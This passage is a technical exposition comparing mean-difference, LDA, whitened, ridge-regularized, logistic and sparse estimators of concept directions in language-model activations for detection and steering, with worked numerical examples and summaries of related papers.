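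How much LDA can help depends on κ, the ratio of the largest within-class variance along any direction to the smallest. By Kantorovich's inequality, LDA can multiply the d′ of the mean difference by at most (κ + 1)/(2√κ). In the example, κ is 9, and LDA reaches the limit of 1.67 because Δ lies midway between the two axes. If κ were 10,000, the limit would be about 50. If the variance is the same in every direction, κ is 1 and the two estimators give the same direction.

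The reciprocal of the limit is also the lowest possible cosine between the two directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma about the angle between them and substitutes either direction for the other in theoretical work where the two are strongly correlated.

Real concepts can lie along directions with very little variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used LDA to plot sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, and the two groups separated cleanly in both Gemma and Llama. The LDA direction held 84.7% of the total variance in Llama but only 0.1% in Gemma, where a single other direction held 46.6%. A detector for Gemma must therefore avoid picking up even a little of the high-variance directions, which is the purpose of multiplying by Σ⁻¹. We can't tell from these percentages how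 badly the mean difference would do, because that depends on how much of Δ lies along the high-variance directions.

All these gains depend on knowing Σ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ is singular, so LDA needs regularization. A correction of −0.8 is also right only while the correlation stays near 0.8.

### What whitening does

Whitening replaces h with Wh, where the matrix W satisfies WΣWᵀ = I. The usual choice is W = Σ^(−1/2). The tilted ellipses become circles, so there is no shared noise left to cancel, and the mean difference is now the best direction for detection. In whitened coordinates the mean difference is WΔ and the score is

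(WΔ)ᵀ(Wh) = ΔᵀWᵀWh = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹h

which is the LDA score.

Whitening doesn't add any information. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (2025) notes that it leaves the standardized distance between the group means unchanged, and in our example this distance is 3.33 before and after. But whitening does improve the simpler estimator. A mean-difference detector has an AUROC of 0.92 in the original coordinates and 0.99 in the whitened ones, while LDA has 0.99 in both. LDA's scores don't depend on the coordinates in which we store the activations, which is a good argument for using it as a detector.

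For steering, the whitening cancels out. Adding WΔ to a whitened activation and then undoing the whitening gives W⁻¹(Wh + WΔ) = h + Δ.

Using Σ^(−1/2)Δ directly on the original activations causes confusion because this vector is neither the LDA direction nor the mean difference. The table compares the three vectors in our example, each rescaled so that its first entry is 1.

| Vector | Direction | d′ on original activations | AUROC | Where it belongs |
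|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.92 | Added to original activations |
| Σ^(−1/2)Δ | (1, −0.5) | 2.98 | 0.98 | Added to or read from whitened activations |
| Σ⁻¹Δ | (1, −0.8) | 3.33 | 0.99 | Read from original activations |

The misplaced vector does fairly well here only because our choice of W happens to suit it. Whitened data stay white after any rotation, so many choices of W are valid. A common one uses the principal components as the new axes and gives WΔ = (1.05, 3.16) in our example. Applying this vector to the original activations would give an AUROC of 0.64. The LDA score and the displacement Δ are the same for every valid W.

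Two methods can estimate the same subspace even if only one of them uses whitening. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five ways of estimating the subspace that holds a concept. One of them, COV, takes the span of the covariances between the activations and the labels. Another, the eraser LEACE, whitens these covariances, finds their span and maps it back to the original space. If the whitening matrix is invertible, mapping back undoes the whitening, so the two subspaces are identical. For a binary concept, both are the line through Δ.

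The choice of texts used to estimate the covariance also matters. Using the covariance of all the labelled examples together, instead of the within-class covariance, changes the length of the reading vector but not its direction. In our example with equal classes, whitening with this overall covariance leaves a within-class variance of 0.26 along the line between the means and 1 across it. The classes are therefore flattened rather than round, but the mean difference still points in the right direction. A covariance from unrelated text gives a different vector, which approximates LDA only if activations on that text vary in roughly the same way as those within each class.

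### Whitening by the vocabulary

The best-known use of whitening for concept directions involves a different covariance. Park and colleagues work with the final-layer activation h, from which a language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(hᵀγ_y), where γ_y is a fixed vector for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore hᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king). If many such pairs differ by roughly the same vector, the average difference γ̄ can be used to read the male-to-female concept from h.

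To steer, we add a vector v to h. This vector should have a positive dot product with γ̄ and a zero dot product with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of the target concept. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. English-to-French and male-to-female are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product, which maps reading vectors onto steering vectors, makes the vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

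Listing enough concepts to find this inner product would be impractical, so they add an assumption. If we pick a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should tell us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This makes the products v₁ᵀγ and v₂ᵀγ uncorrelated for the steering vectors of two such concepts, so v₁ᵀCov(γ)v₂ = 0. Now set

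v = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄

for each concept. The condition becomes v₁ᵀγ̄₂ = 0, which means that steering along the first concept leaves the second alone. The matching inner product of two word-difference vectors a and b is aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b.

The assumption leaves d numbers in the inner product free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

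The formula looks like LDA but has a different input and output. LDA turns a difference between activations into a vector for reading activations, whereas Park and colleagues turn a difference between word vectors, which already reads activations, into a vector for adding to them. They also compute the covariance from the vocabulary's word vectors instead of from activations. So their work doesn't imply that LDA's Σ⁻¹Δ is a good steering vector.

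"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the word pairs pointed in a common direction; the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the paper's inner product, though related ones, such as the language pairs, were less so. A French-to-Spanish vector made only from word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female vector did not. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen" and, at higher strengths, to "queen".

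Later work has extended the method to more models and languages. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) studies 17 models and associates concepts with directions in which the vocabulary vectors vary little. Its main result hardly changes if the covariance is computed without subtracting the mean. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) whitens by the vocabulary to compare concept directions across languages.

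### An LDA estimator for word categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, handle such categories with a variant of LDA. They require the vector for "animal" to make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two of them. They prove that all animal words, such as "dog" and "cat", must then have the same inner product with the vector, and that with a suitable origin every other word has an inner product of zero.

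This suggests looking for a direction along which the animal words have a large average and little variance. Once the whole vocabulary has been whitened and centred, the estimator is C⁻¹ḡ, where ḡ and C are the mean and covariance of the animal words. Unlike ordinary LDA, it uses the covariance of only one class, and the vocabulary average, which centring has moved to zero, replaces the mean of the second class. Most categories contain far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so C is estimated with shrinkage.

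The LDA direction is a linear readout of word vectors and, as explained above, any such readout is the right kind of object to add to activations. It can therefore be used for steering in this setting, even though it is fitted to word vectors rather than activations.

The experiment covered 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each category, the experimenters fitted a vector in Gemma-2B to 70% of the words and tested it on the rest. They scaled the scores so that the training words averaged 1. For most noun categories, the unseen words also scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the experimenters shuffled the word vectors, the unseen words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the estimator finds something real about the categories.

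Steering gave similarly clean results. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by −0.06, although the change for individual word pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.2. At this layer, the change in log-odds between two words is vᵀ(γ₁ − γ₀), whatever the text. The test therefore measures how the word vectors are arranged, and doesn't show how adding a vector at an earlier layer would affect what the model writes.

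The paper also claims that hierarchy appears as perpendicularity, so that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening produces this almost automatically. If a vocabulary had no more words than dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then show the predicted pattern. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the post's experiments, which used the original code, similar geometry appeared for nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and for untrained word vectors. Words for joy also scored around zero on the sadness direction, where one might expect negative scores.

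The last finding is less damaging than it looks, because the theory predicts a score of zero for every word outside the category. The nonsense categories are a more serious problem, though Park and colleagues had included a control that partly answers it. When they fitted parent and child categories to all their words, the perpendicularity remained even with shuffled word vectors, so in that version it came from the overlap between the word lists. When they drew a separate 70% sample for each category, it held for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosine was around −0.2. Still, near-perpendicularity after whitening is weak evidence by itself. The success on unseen words is stronger evidence, because there is no reason for the unseen members of a nonsense category to score highly.

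The results in both papers apply only to the final layer, while most work on detection and steering uses earlier layers. At those layers, no vocabulary of output vectors interacts directly with the activations, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry there as an open question.

### Unequal covariances and non-Gaussian classes

The main objection to LDA is that its optimality proof relies on assumptions that real activations may not meet. The textbook chapter *Linear discriminant analysis* recommends checking by drawing an ellipse for each class's covariance and comparing the ellipses with the data from many angles. In its examples, measurements of three penguin species pass, while data on the causes of bushfires fail because the spread differs between causes and isn't elliptical. Nobody can inspect thousands of dimensions this way, but plotting each class's scores along the LDA direction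 is easy.

Suppose first that the classes are Gaussian with different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₀. The difference between the scores of two random examples, one from each class, is still Gaussian, so

AUROC = Φ( wᵀΔ / √(wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)w) )

The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the best w is (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹Δ. So LDA still has the highest AUROC of any linear score if we average the two covariances with equal weight. The usual pooled Σ weights them by the number of examples, which can give a worse direction when one class is much larger. The linear score with the fewest errors at a single threshold may also need different weights.

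When the classes have different covariances, LDA loses its advantage over nonlinear scores, because the terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h no longer cancel and the optimal score is quadratic. In an extreme case, the classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction. Every linear score then has an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance from the mean along that direction has an AUROC of 0.80. LDA can also stop cancelling noise. If the correlation in our example were 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, the average covariance would be the identity matrix and LDA would reduce to the mean difference.

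Heavy tails do less harm to LDA if the classes have the same elliptical shape. The scores along any direction then have the same distribution apart from location and scale, so a higher d′ always means a higher AUROC, and LDA remains the best linear score. If the density also falls steadily with distance from the mean and the classes are equally common, no rule makes fewer errors than the LDA boundary.

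Sparse features are more troublesome, because their distributions are far from elliptical. Suppose the cat example has the same directions and noise as before, but happiness is absent from 99% of texts and has a strength of 20 in the rest, regardless of whether they mention cats. Its variance is 3.96, so LDA cancels it almost completely, which raises d′ from 0.81 for the mean difference to 2.55 for LDA. But the cancelling also adds noise from the second coordinate and shrinks the cat signal, which makes the score worse for the 99% of texts without happiness. LDA is therefore a slightly worse detector overall, with an AUROC of 0.964 compared with 0.978 for the mean difference, even though its d′ is three times as high.

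## The case for regularized estimators when examples are few

LDA is the better detector when we know Σ, but in practice we must estimate Σ from labelled examples, and there are rarely enough of them. With d = 4,096, the matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. With 512 texts in two classes, as in the experiments of von Rütte and colleagues, the estimated matrix has variance in at most 510 directions and none in the other 3,586, so LDA cannot invert it. The mean difference Δ avoids this problem, but it ignores the correlations that we can estimate from the 512 texts. Regularized estimators use those correlations while limiting how far they turn the direction away from Δ.

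### From LDA to the mean difference

The ridge-regularized direction introduced earlier runs from the LDA direction at small λ to the mean difference at large λ:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which activations vary without correlation, and the eigenvalues e_k are the variances along them. To compute w_λ, we divide the component of Δ along each eigenvector by e_k + λ. If λ is much larger than every variance, the divisors are nearly equal, so w_λ points nearly along Δ. If λ is much smaller than every variance, the divisors are close to e_k, so w_λ is close to Σ⁻¹Δ.

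In the earlier example, Δ = (2, 0), both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. Adding λ to both variances leaves the covariance at 0.8, so w_λ is proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). The average variance τ is 1, so λ is in units of τ.

| λ | Direction | d′ | AUROC | Cosine with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, −0.8) | 3.33 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.73) | 3.31 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 2.77 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
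| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 2.12 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1 |

Regularization only does harm in this table, because we know Σ exactly. Now suppose that the correlation of 0.8 arose by chance in the sample and the true correlation is 0. LDA then corrects for correlated noise that doesn't exist, and its d′ falls to 1.56, below the 2.00 of the mean difference, while λ = 1 gives 1.86. So λ = 1 loses about a third as much as LDA when the correlation is spurious, while still keeping more than half of LDA's gain when it is real.

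With 100 examples, the chance correlation between two coordinates is usually about 0.1. But LDA uses the correlations between millions of pairs at once. Some combinations of coordinates will have an estimated variance far below their true variance, and LDA gives those combinations the most weight.

### When the estimate has no inverse

Let Σ̂ and Δ̂ be the estimated within-class covariance and difference in class means. With fewer examples than dimensions, w_λ no longer approaches an LDA direction as λ shrinks to 0. Sadeghi and Becker derive the direction it approaches instead. The vector λw_λ has the same direction as w_λ, and in it the component of Δ̂ along each eigenvector of Σ̂ is multiplied by λ/(e_k + λ), where e_k is the variance along that eigenvector. As λ shrinks, this factor goes to 0 if e_k is positive and equals 1 if e_k is zero. The direction of w_λ therefore approaches that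 of the part of Δ̂ perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the training set.

Along this limiting direction, all training examples with the concept have one score, and all those without it have another. Statisticians call this data piling. Many directions produce it when dimensions outnumber examples. The limit of w_λ is the maximal data piling direction, which *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) defines as the one with the widest gap between the two piles. The estimated d′ is infinite, but only because the sample contains no evidence about how activations vary along that direction.

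A version of the two-dimensional example with only three texts shows how unreliable the limit can be. Suppose two of the texts are in the same class and Δ̂ is exactly right. The only within-class deviation is then the difference between those two texts. If it lies along (1, 1), the limit is (1, −1), which has a d′ of 3.16. If it lies along (2, 1), the limit is (1, −2), whose d′ of 1.49 is worse than that of the mean difference. In both cases, the training scores separate the classes perfectly.

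Some software uses the pseudoinverse of Σ̂, which inverts the matrix inside the span of the within-class deviations and sets everything outside to zero. The resulting "LDA direction" lies in that span and is therefore orthogonal to the limit of w_λ. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) points out that the pseudoinverse discards information about the class difference, and argues that the maximal data piling direction is the better extension of Fisher's discriminant to high dimensions. An experimenter who reports using LDA on a few hundred activations should therefore state how the software handled the singular Σ̂.

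### Shrinking the estimated variances

Having more examples than dimensions makes Σ̂ invertible but doesn't make it accurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that, with 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. LDA would give the direction with the lowest estimate 34 times the weight of the direction with the highest, although both are equally noisy. Adding λ = 1 to every estimated variance reduces the ratio to 3.6. With only 200 examples, 198 directions have estimated variances between about 13 and 31, and the rest have an estimated variance of 0.

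Ridge regularization counteracts this spread by pulling every variance towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) traces its use in LDA to Jerome Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis of 1989. In its linear form, Friedman's method replaces Σ̂ with the mixture

(1 − s)Σ̂ + sτI

where s is between 0 and 1. Setting s = λ/(λ + τ) makes this matrix proportional to Σ̂ + λI, so the two methods give the same directions. At λ = τ, the estimate and the equal-variance matrix τI have equal weight, which makes τ a natural unit for λ.

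In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that computes s from the data without held-out examples. The formula is designed to minimise the expected squared error in the entries of the covariance matrix. But the best estimate of Σ doesn't necessarily give the best detector, because only errors that change Σ⁻¹Δ affect detection.

The same distortion affects whitening. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, simulated 5,000 points from two clusters in 500 dimensions. With the true covariance, their version of whitening makes the two cluster means perpendicular. With the estimated covariance, the means were still not perpendicular, and they became parallel when noise hid one of the two directions that span them. The paper corrects the estimated variances and also allows for errors in the estimated eigenvectors,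 which tuning λ cannot do. However, the correction assumes that noise has equal variance in every direction, which is far from true of activations.

### The mean difference is noisy too

Regularization towards Δ̂ helps only as far as Δ̂ itself is accurate. The mean of n₁ independent activations has covariance Σ/n₁ around the true class mean, and the other class mean has covariance Σ/n₀. The errors add when we subtract one mean from the other, so

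E‖Δ̂ − Δ‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where tr(Σ), the trace, is the total variance over all dimensions. Take d = 4,096, a variance of 1 in every direction and a true difference of length 4. With 100 examples per class, the expected squared error is 82, compared with 16 for the squared length of Δ. The error is nearly perpendicular to Δ, because almost all directions in a large space are, so the cosine between Δ̂ and Δ is about 4/√(16 + 82) = 0.40. With 1,000 examples per class it is 0.81.

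A vector can detect a concept well while pointing mostly in directions unrelated to it. With equal variances, d′ is 4 times the cosine. With 100 examples per class, the cosine is 0.40, so d′ is 1.6 and the AUROC is 0.87. With 1,000 per class, the AUROC is 0.99, close to the maximum of 0.998.

Pairing each text that has the concept with one on the same topic that lacks it can reduce the error in Δ̂, because variation due to the topic cancels in the difference. If topics account for half of the within-class variance, the expected squared error also halves. No choice of λ has this effect, since λ only changes how we use Δ̂ after measuring it.

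### What theory predicts when dimensions outnumber examples

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares LDA using the pseudoinverse of Σ̂ with a diagonal rule, which divides each coordinate of Δ̂ by its estimated variance and ignores all correlations. The comparison covers Gaussian classes with a common covariance whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants, and it uses the worst case over all such problems of a given difficulty.

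As the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, the worst-case error of the pseudoinverse rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The proof uses the case where all true variances are equal. The eigenvectors of Σ̂ then point in random directions, so the span of 198 of them in 4,096 dimensions contains on average about 5% of the squared length of the difference between the class means. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) shows that LDA falls short of the best possible error even if the ratio of dimensions to examples just stays above some constant greater than 1.

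The diagonal rule keeps working as long as the number of examples grows faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Its worst-case error depends on K, the largest possible ratio between eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If the classes are 4 standard deviations apart along the best direction, the lowest possible error is 2.3%, and the bound for the diagonal rule is 12.5% at K = 10. The gap can be larger. In an example from *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), the diagonal rule has an error rate of 30.9% and LDA has 6.7%, even though both use the true means and covariance.

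The diagonal rule's success also depends on Bickel and Levina's assumption that the class means are concentrated in the early coordinates of an ordering known in advance, so they can be estimated accurately from few examples. Fan and Fan (2007), in *High Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, show that without this assumption the diagonal rule, too, can do no better than guessing. Estimating each coordinate of the mean adds a little error, and the accumulated error can overwhelm the difference between the classes unless the squared distance between them grows at least as fast as √(d/n), where n is the total number of examples. They propose keeping only a few coordinates, an idea that sparse estimators take further.

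Neither theorem covers w_λ at intermediate values of λ. Dobriban and Wager (2015) derive the error of w_λ in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* for the case where d and n are both large and their ratio is fixed. They assume Gaussian classes of equal size and a Δ with independent random coordinates, so that the difference between the classes doesn't favour directions of high or low variance. Their formula can be rewritten to give the fraction of the best possible d′ that w_λ achieves.

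When all the true variances are equal, this fraction is a product of two factors. The first accounts for error in the estimated means and gives the cosines of 0.40 and 0.81 above. The second accounts for error in the estimate of Σ. As λ → 0, the second factor approaches √(1 − n/d) when there are fewer examples than dimensions and √(1 − d/n) when there are more. The table applies the formula to the example with d = 4,096 and a difference of length 4.

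| Examples in total | Mean difference | λ = τ | λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 40,960 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The zero-regularization limit does worst when there are as many examples as dimensions. With 200 examples, the limit removes only 198 dimensions from Δ̂, so the resulting direction stays close to the mean difference. With 4,096 examples, almost no dimensions remain outside the span of the class-centred examples, and Σ̂ has many directions whose estimated variance is close to zero by chance. Collecting more labelled texts can therefore make an unregularized detector worse.

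The mean difference has the lowest error rate throughout this table because the variances are equal, which leaves no noise for LDA to cancel. Dobriban and Wager show that equal variances are the worst case for LDA, and that the mean difference does worst when the variances are as uneven as allowed. Suppose half of the directions have a variance of 0.1 and half a variance of 1.9, the difference has length 2, and there are as many examples as dimensions. By their formulas, the mean difference has an error rate of 28%. The error rate of w_λ is 20% at λ = τ, 11% at 0.1τ and 13% at 0.01τ, and it rises to 50% as λ → 0. The strongest argument for w_λ is that an intermediate λ can make fewer than half as many errors as either the mean difference or the limit λ → 0.

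Simulations in the paper support the formulas at moderate sizes. One set used 500 examples in 500 dimensions, with correlations between neighbouring coordinates. Unregularized LDA did poorly at every strength of correlation. With a small positive λ, the error fell as the correlations grew stronger, because there was more shared noise to cancel. Another set compared two covariance matrices with similar ratios between their largest and smallest variances and the same lowest possible error of 1%. The error of w_λ was much higher for one than for the other, so we can't choose λ from that ratio alone.

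Real activations violate some of these assumptions, since a concept's mean difference may lie more along low-variance or high-variance directions. The theory is more useful for explaining why an intermediate λ can work best than for predicting the best value.

### Logistic probes and the widest gap

Logistic regression also needs regularization when examples are few. A linear score can separate up to d + 1 activations in d dimensions however we label them, unless the points are specially aligned. With 200 texts in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that it has found the concept.

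Once a direction separates the classes, making w longer always lowers the log-loss, so without a penalty there is no finite solution. An example's margin is its score, with the sign reversed for examples without the concept. When w is long, an example with margin m adds about e^(−m) to the loss, so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. The examples closest to the boundary therefore account for almost the whole loss, and the best direction for a given length is the one that maximises the smallest margin. A weakly penalised probe can have a long w, so it approaches the maximum-margin direction.

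Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction even without a penalty. It converges so slowly that the direction keeps changing long after the training loss is tiny. Because stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty, the number of training steps is a hidden tuning choice.

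If every training example is equally close to the boundary, the maximum-margin direction is the maximal data piling direction, and the weakly penalised probe agrees with w_λ at small λ. Otherwise, the maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, so replacing one of them can change it noticeably. The mean difference gives every example in a class the same weight.

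In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a well-chosen penalty helps. RAPTOR is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each model, layer and concept to maximise accuracy on validation examples. They compared RAPTOR with the mean difference and with a probe whose penalty was fixed in advance, using six language models and six datasets. The accuracies below are averages over all 36 model-dataset pairs.

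| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 81.9% |

Tuning mattered more than the choice between a fixed-penalty probe and the mean difference, at least at the best layer. On the Common dataset, the mean difference beat the fixed-penalty probe in all six models, and the tuned probe beat both. The comparison is a little unfair to the mean difference because Gao and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, and set the mean difference's threshold at the midpoint between the class means. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it does not depend on a single threshold.

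RAPTOR also divides each activation coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. With a very strong penalty, the fitted weights are then proportional to the differences between the standardised means. Converting them back to the original coordinates divides by the standard deviation again, so the result is the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, which is essentially Bickel and Levina's diagonal rule. A very strongly penalised probe on standardised activations therefore gives this direction rather than Δ, and the difference matters if a few coordinates have very large variances.

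### How reproducible the directions are

The true Δ is unknown in a real model, but we can check whether another sample gives the same vector. We can do this by splitting the examples into two halves, estimating a direction from each and taking the cosine between them. If the errors of the two halves are independent and nearly perpendicular, this split-half agreement is about the square of each half's cosine with the true direction. In the example with 100 texts per class, the agreement would be only about 0.09.

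*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) measured how closely sentiment directions estimated from separate halves of the data agreed in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of messages across 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, so each direction came from about 30 pairs. They kept each topic within one half because shared topics would have inflated the agreement.

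Across four models, agreement for the mean difference at the last token was 0.74–0.87 in English, 0.59–0.76 in Hausa and 0.10–0.40 in Yoruba. The English figures are far above the example's 0.09 despite the smaller sample, possibly because variance is concentrated in fewer directions than the example assumes. The matched pairs probably helped too. Agreement can be low even when a probe classifies above chance. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma 4 model, agreement was 0.10, but a logistic probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, which was reliably above chance.

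Said and colleagues then compared the mean difference with the weights of logistic probes on the same halves. In English, at the last token of the smallest Gemma model, agreement was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for the weights. Agreement was higher for the mean difference in all 23 combinations of model, language and method of reading activations, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. But they had chosen the layers to maximise the agreement of the mean difference, and they used the same penalty throughout, although tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

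The RAPTOR experiments suggest that tuning the penalty makes a probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues refitted each direction 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the labelled texts, and averaged the cosines between the resulting directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty one. The mean-difference direction was more stable than either on average. These scores aren't comparable with split-half agreement, because any two of the 20 runs share most of their texts.

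A reproducible direction can still be the wrong one, because split-half agreement measures random error, and a confound present in both halves raises the agreement. For one model's Yoruba activations, averaged over tokens, Said and colleagues found a layer where agreement reached 0.94, but the direction there had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded such layers by limiting the overlap with sentence length.

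### Choosing λ

For detection, we can choose λ by AUROC on held-out examples. The same grid works across models if its values are in units of τ. Sadeghi and Becker used 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the one before, and added the mean difference as an endpoint. Texts that share a topic or a source should stay on the same side of the split, as in the experiment on Yoruba and Hausa. We need a third set of examples for the final score, because the best of 14 results on one set will be partly due to luck.

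Validation sets are often too small to show which of two neighbouring values of λ is better. With 20 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05. A common rule in statistics is to choose the most strongly regularized estimate that scores within one standard error of the best, which here means the largest such λ. This choice also gives the direction closest to Δ̂. When there are too few labels to hold any out, the Ledoit–Wolf formula or λ = τ is a reasonable default.

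The best λ can be negative. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies models with few examples, a very large number of dimensions and classes with different covariances. In some of these models, only a negative λ gives perfect classification of new examples after projection onto a suitable subspace. In one of Dobriban and Wager's models, the best λ rose as the classes moved further apart, so a clearer difference between the classes does not justify a smaller λ.

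Held-out AUROC is the wrong criterion for choosing λ for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that detection worked best with λ near τ, while steering worked best with larger values, closer to the mean difference. It makes sense to start with Δ̂, and to try smaller values of λ only if we can measure the model's behaviour on separate prompts, at steering strengths that cause equal side effects. When labelled examples are scarce, collecting more examples or better-matched pairs may improve a steering vector more than tuning λ, because error in Δ̂ affects every estimator in the family.

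## The case for sparse estimators

Ridge regularization keeps all d entries of a direction and limits their size. A sparse estimator sets most of them to zero, which helps if the concept involves only a few. Finding ten useful coordinates among 4,096 is a much smaller problem than estimating a full covariance matrix, and the number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of d. A short list of coordinates is also easier to inspect.

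Researchers call three different methods sparse:

- L1-penalized logistic regression and sparse LDA look for a direction with few nonzero entries, so that only a few neurons (coordinates of h) affect the score. For this to work, the best reading direction must be sparse in the network's own coordinates.
- Probes on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) use a few units of its learned dictionary, and each unit may involve every neuron. The concept must match a small number of units.
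- Sparse coding takes each new activation and searches for a few dictionary entries that add up to it. Each text must contain few features, but a feature's direction can have any number of nonzero entries.

### Sparsity depends on the basis

An L1 penalty favours directions near the coordinate axes, whereas the mean difference and ridge-regularized LDA rotate along with the data. The penalty depends on the axes because rotating a vector can change the sum of its absolute entries but not its length. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation turns a vector with a single entry of 1 into one with 4,096 entries of typical size 1/64, raising the sum from 1 to about 51.

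This is a problem in the residual stream, where the layers read and write through full matrices and nothing obvious ties a feature to one axis. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues consider it unlikely that activations have privileged dimensions (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). The neurons inside a feed-forward block are better candidates for privileged dimensions, because the network applies a nonlinearity to each one separately, but superposition can still spread features across them.

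An SAE learns a new basis from unlabelled activations, and a concept that is dense in h may need only one unit in that basis. But if a concept is spread across hundreds of units, a probe limited to 16 of them misses most of the evidence, while a single vector in activation space may still detect the concept well.

### Estimating Σ⁻¹Δ directly

LDA uses the covariance and the mean difference only through the product Σ⁻¹Δ, which is the solution of Σw = Δ. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, therefore estimate the product without inverting anything. Their linear programming discriminant (LPD) solves

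minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to |(Σ̂w − Δ̂)_k| ≤ t for every coordinate k

The constraint requires w to solve the LDA equation approximately. The tolerance t, which can be set by cross-validation, allows for sampling error in Σ̂ and Δ̂. Among the vectors that satisfy the constraint, the method selects the one with the smallest L1 norm, which tends to have many zeros.

In the earlier example with Δ = (2, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, t = 0 gives the LDA direction (1, −0.8) and t = 0.5 gives (1, −0.64). The second entry is exactly zero once t reaches 0.89, and both entries are zero once t reaches 2.

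The guarantee applies to Gaussian classes of comparable size, with variances that stay between two positive constants in every direction. If the number of nonzero entries in Σ⁻¹Δ grows more slowly than √(n/log d), the error rate of LPD approaches that of LDA with the true Σ and Δ. For d = 4,096, √(n/log d) is about 8 with 512 examples and 35 with 10,000. The theorem is asymptotic, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how sparse Σ⁻¹Δ should be. Another theorem covers the case where Σ⁻¹Δ has many small entries.

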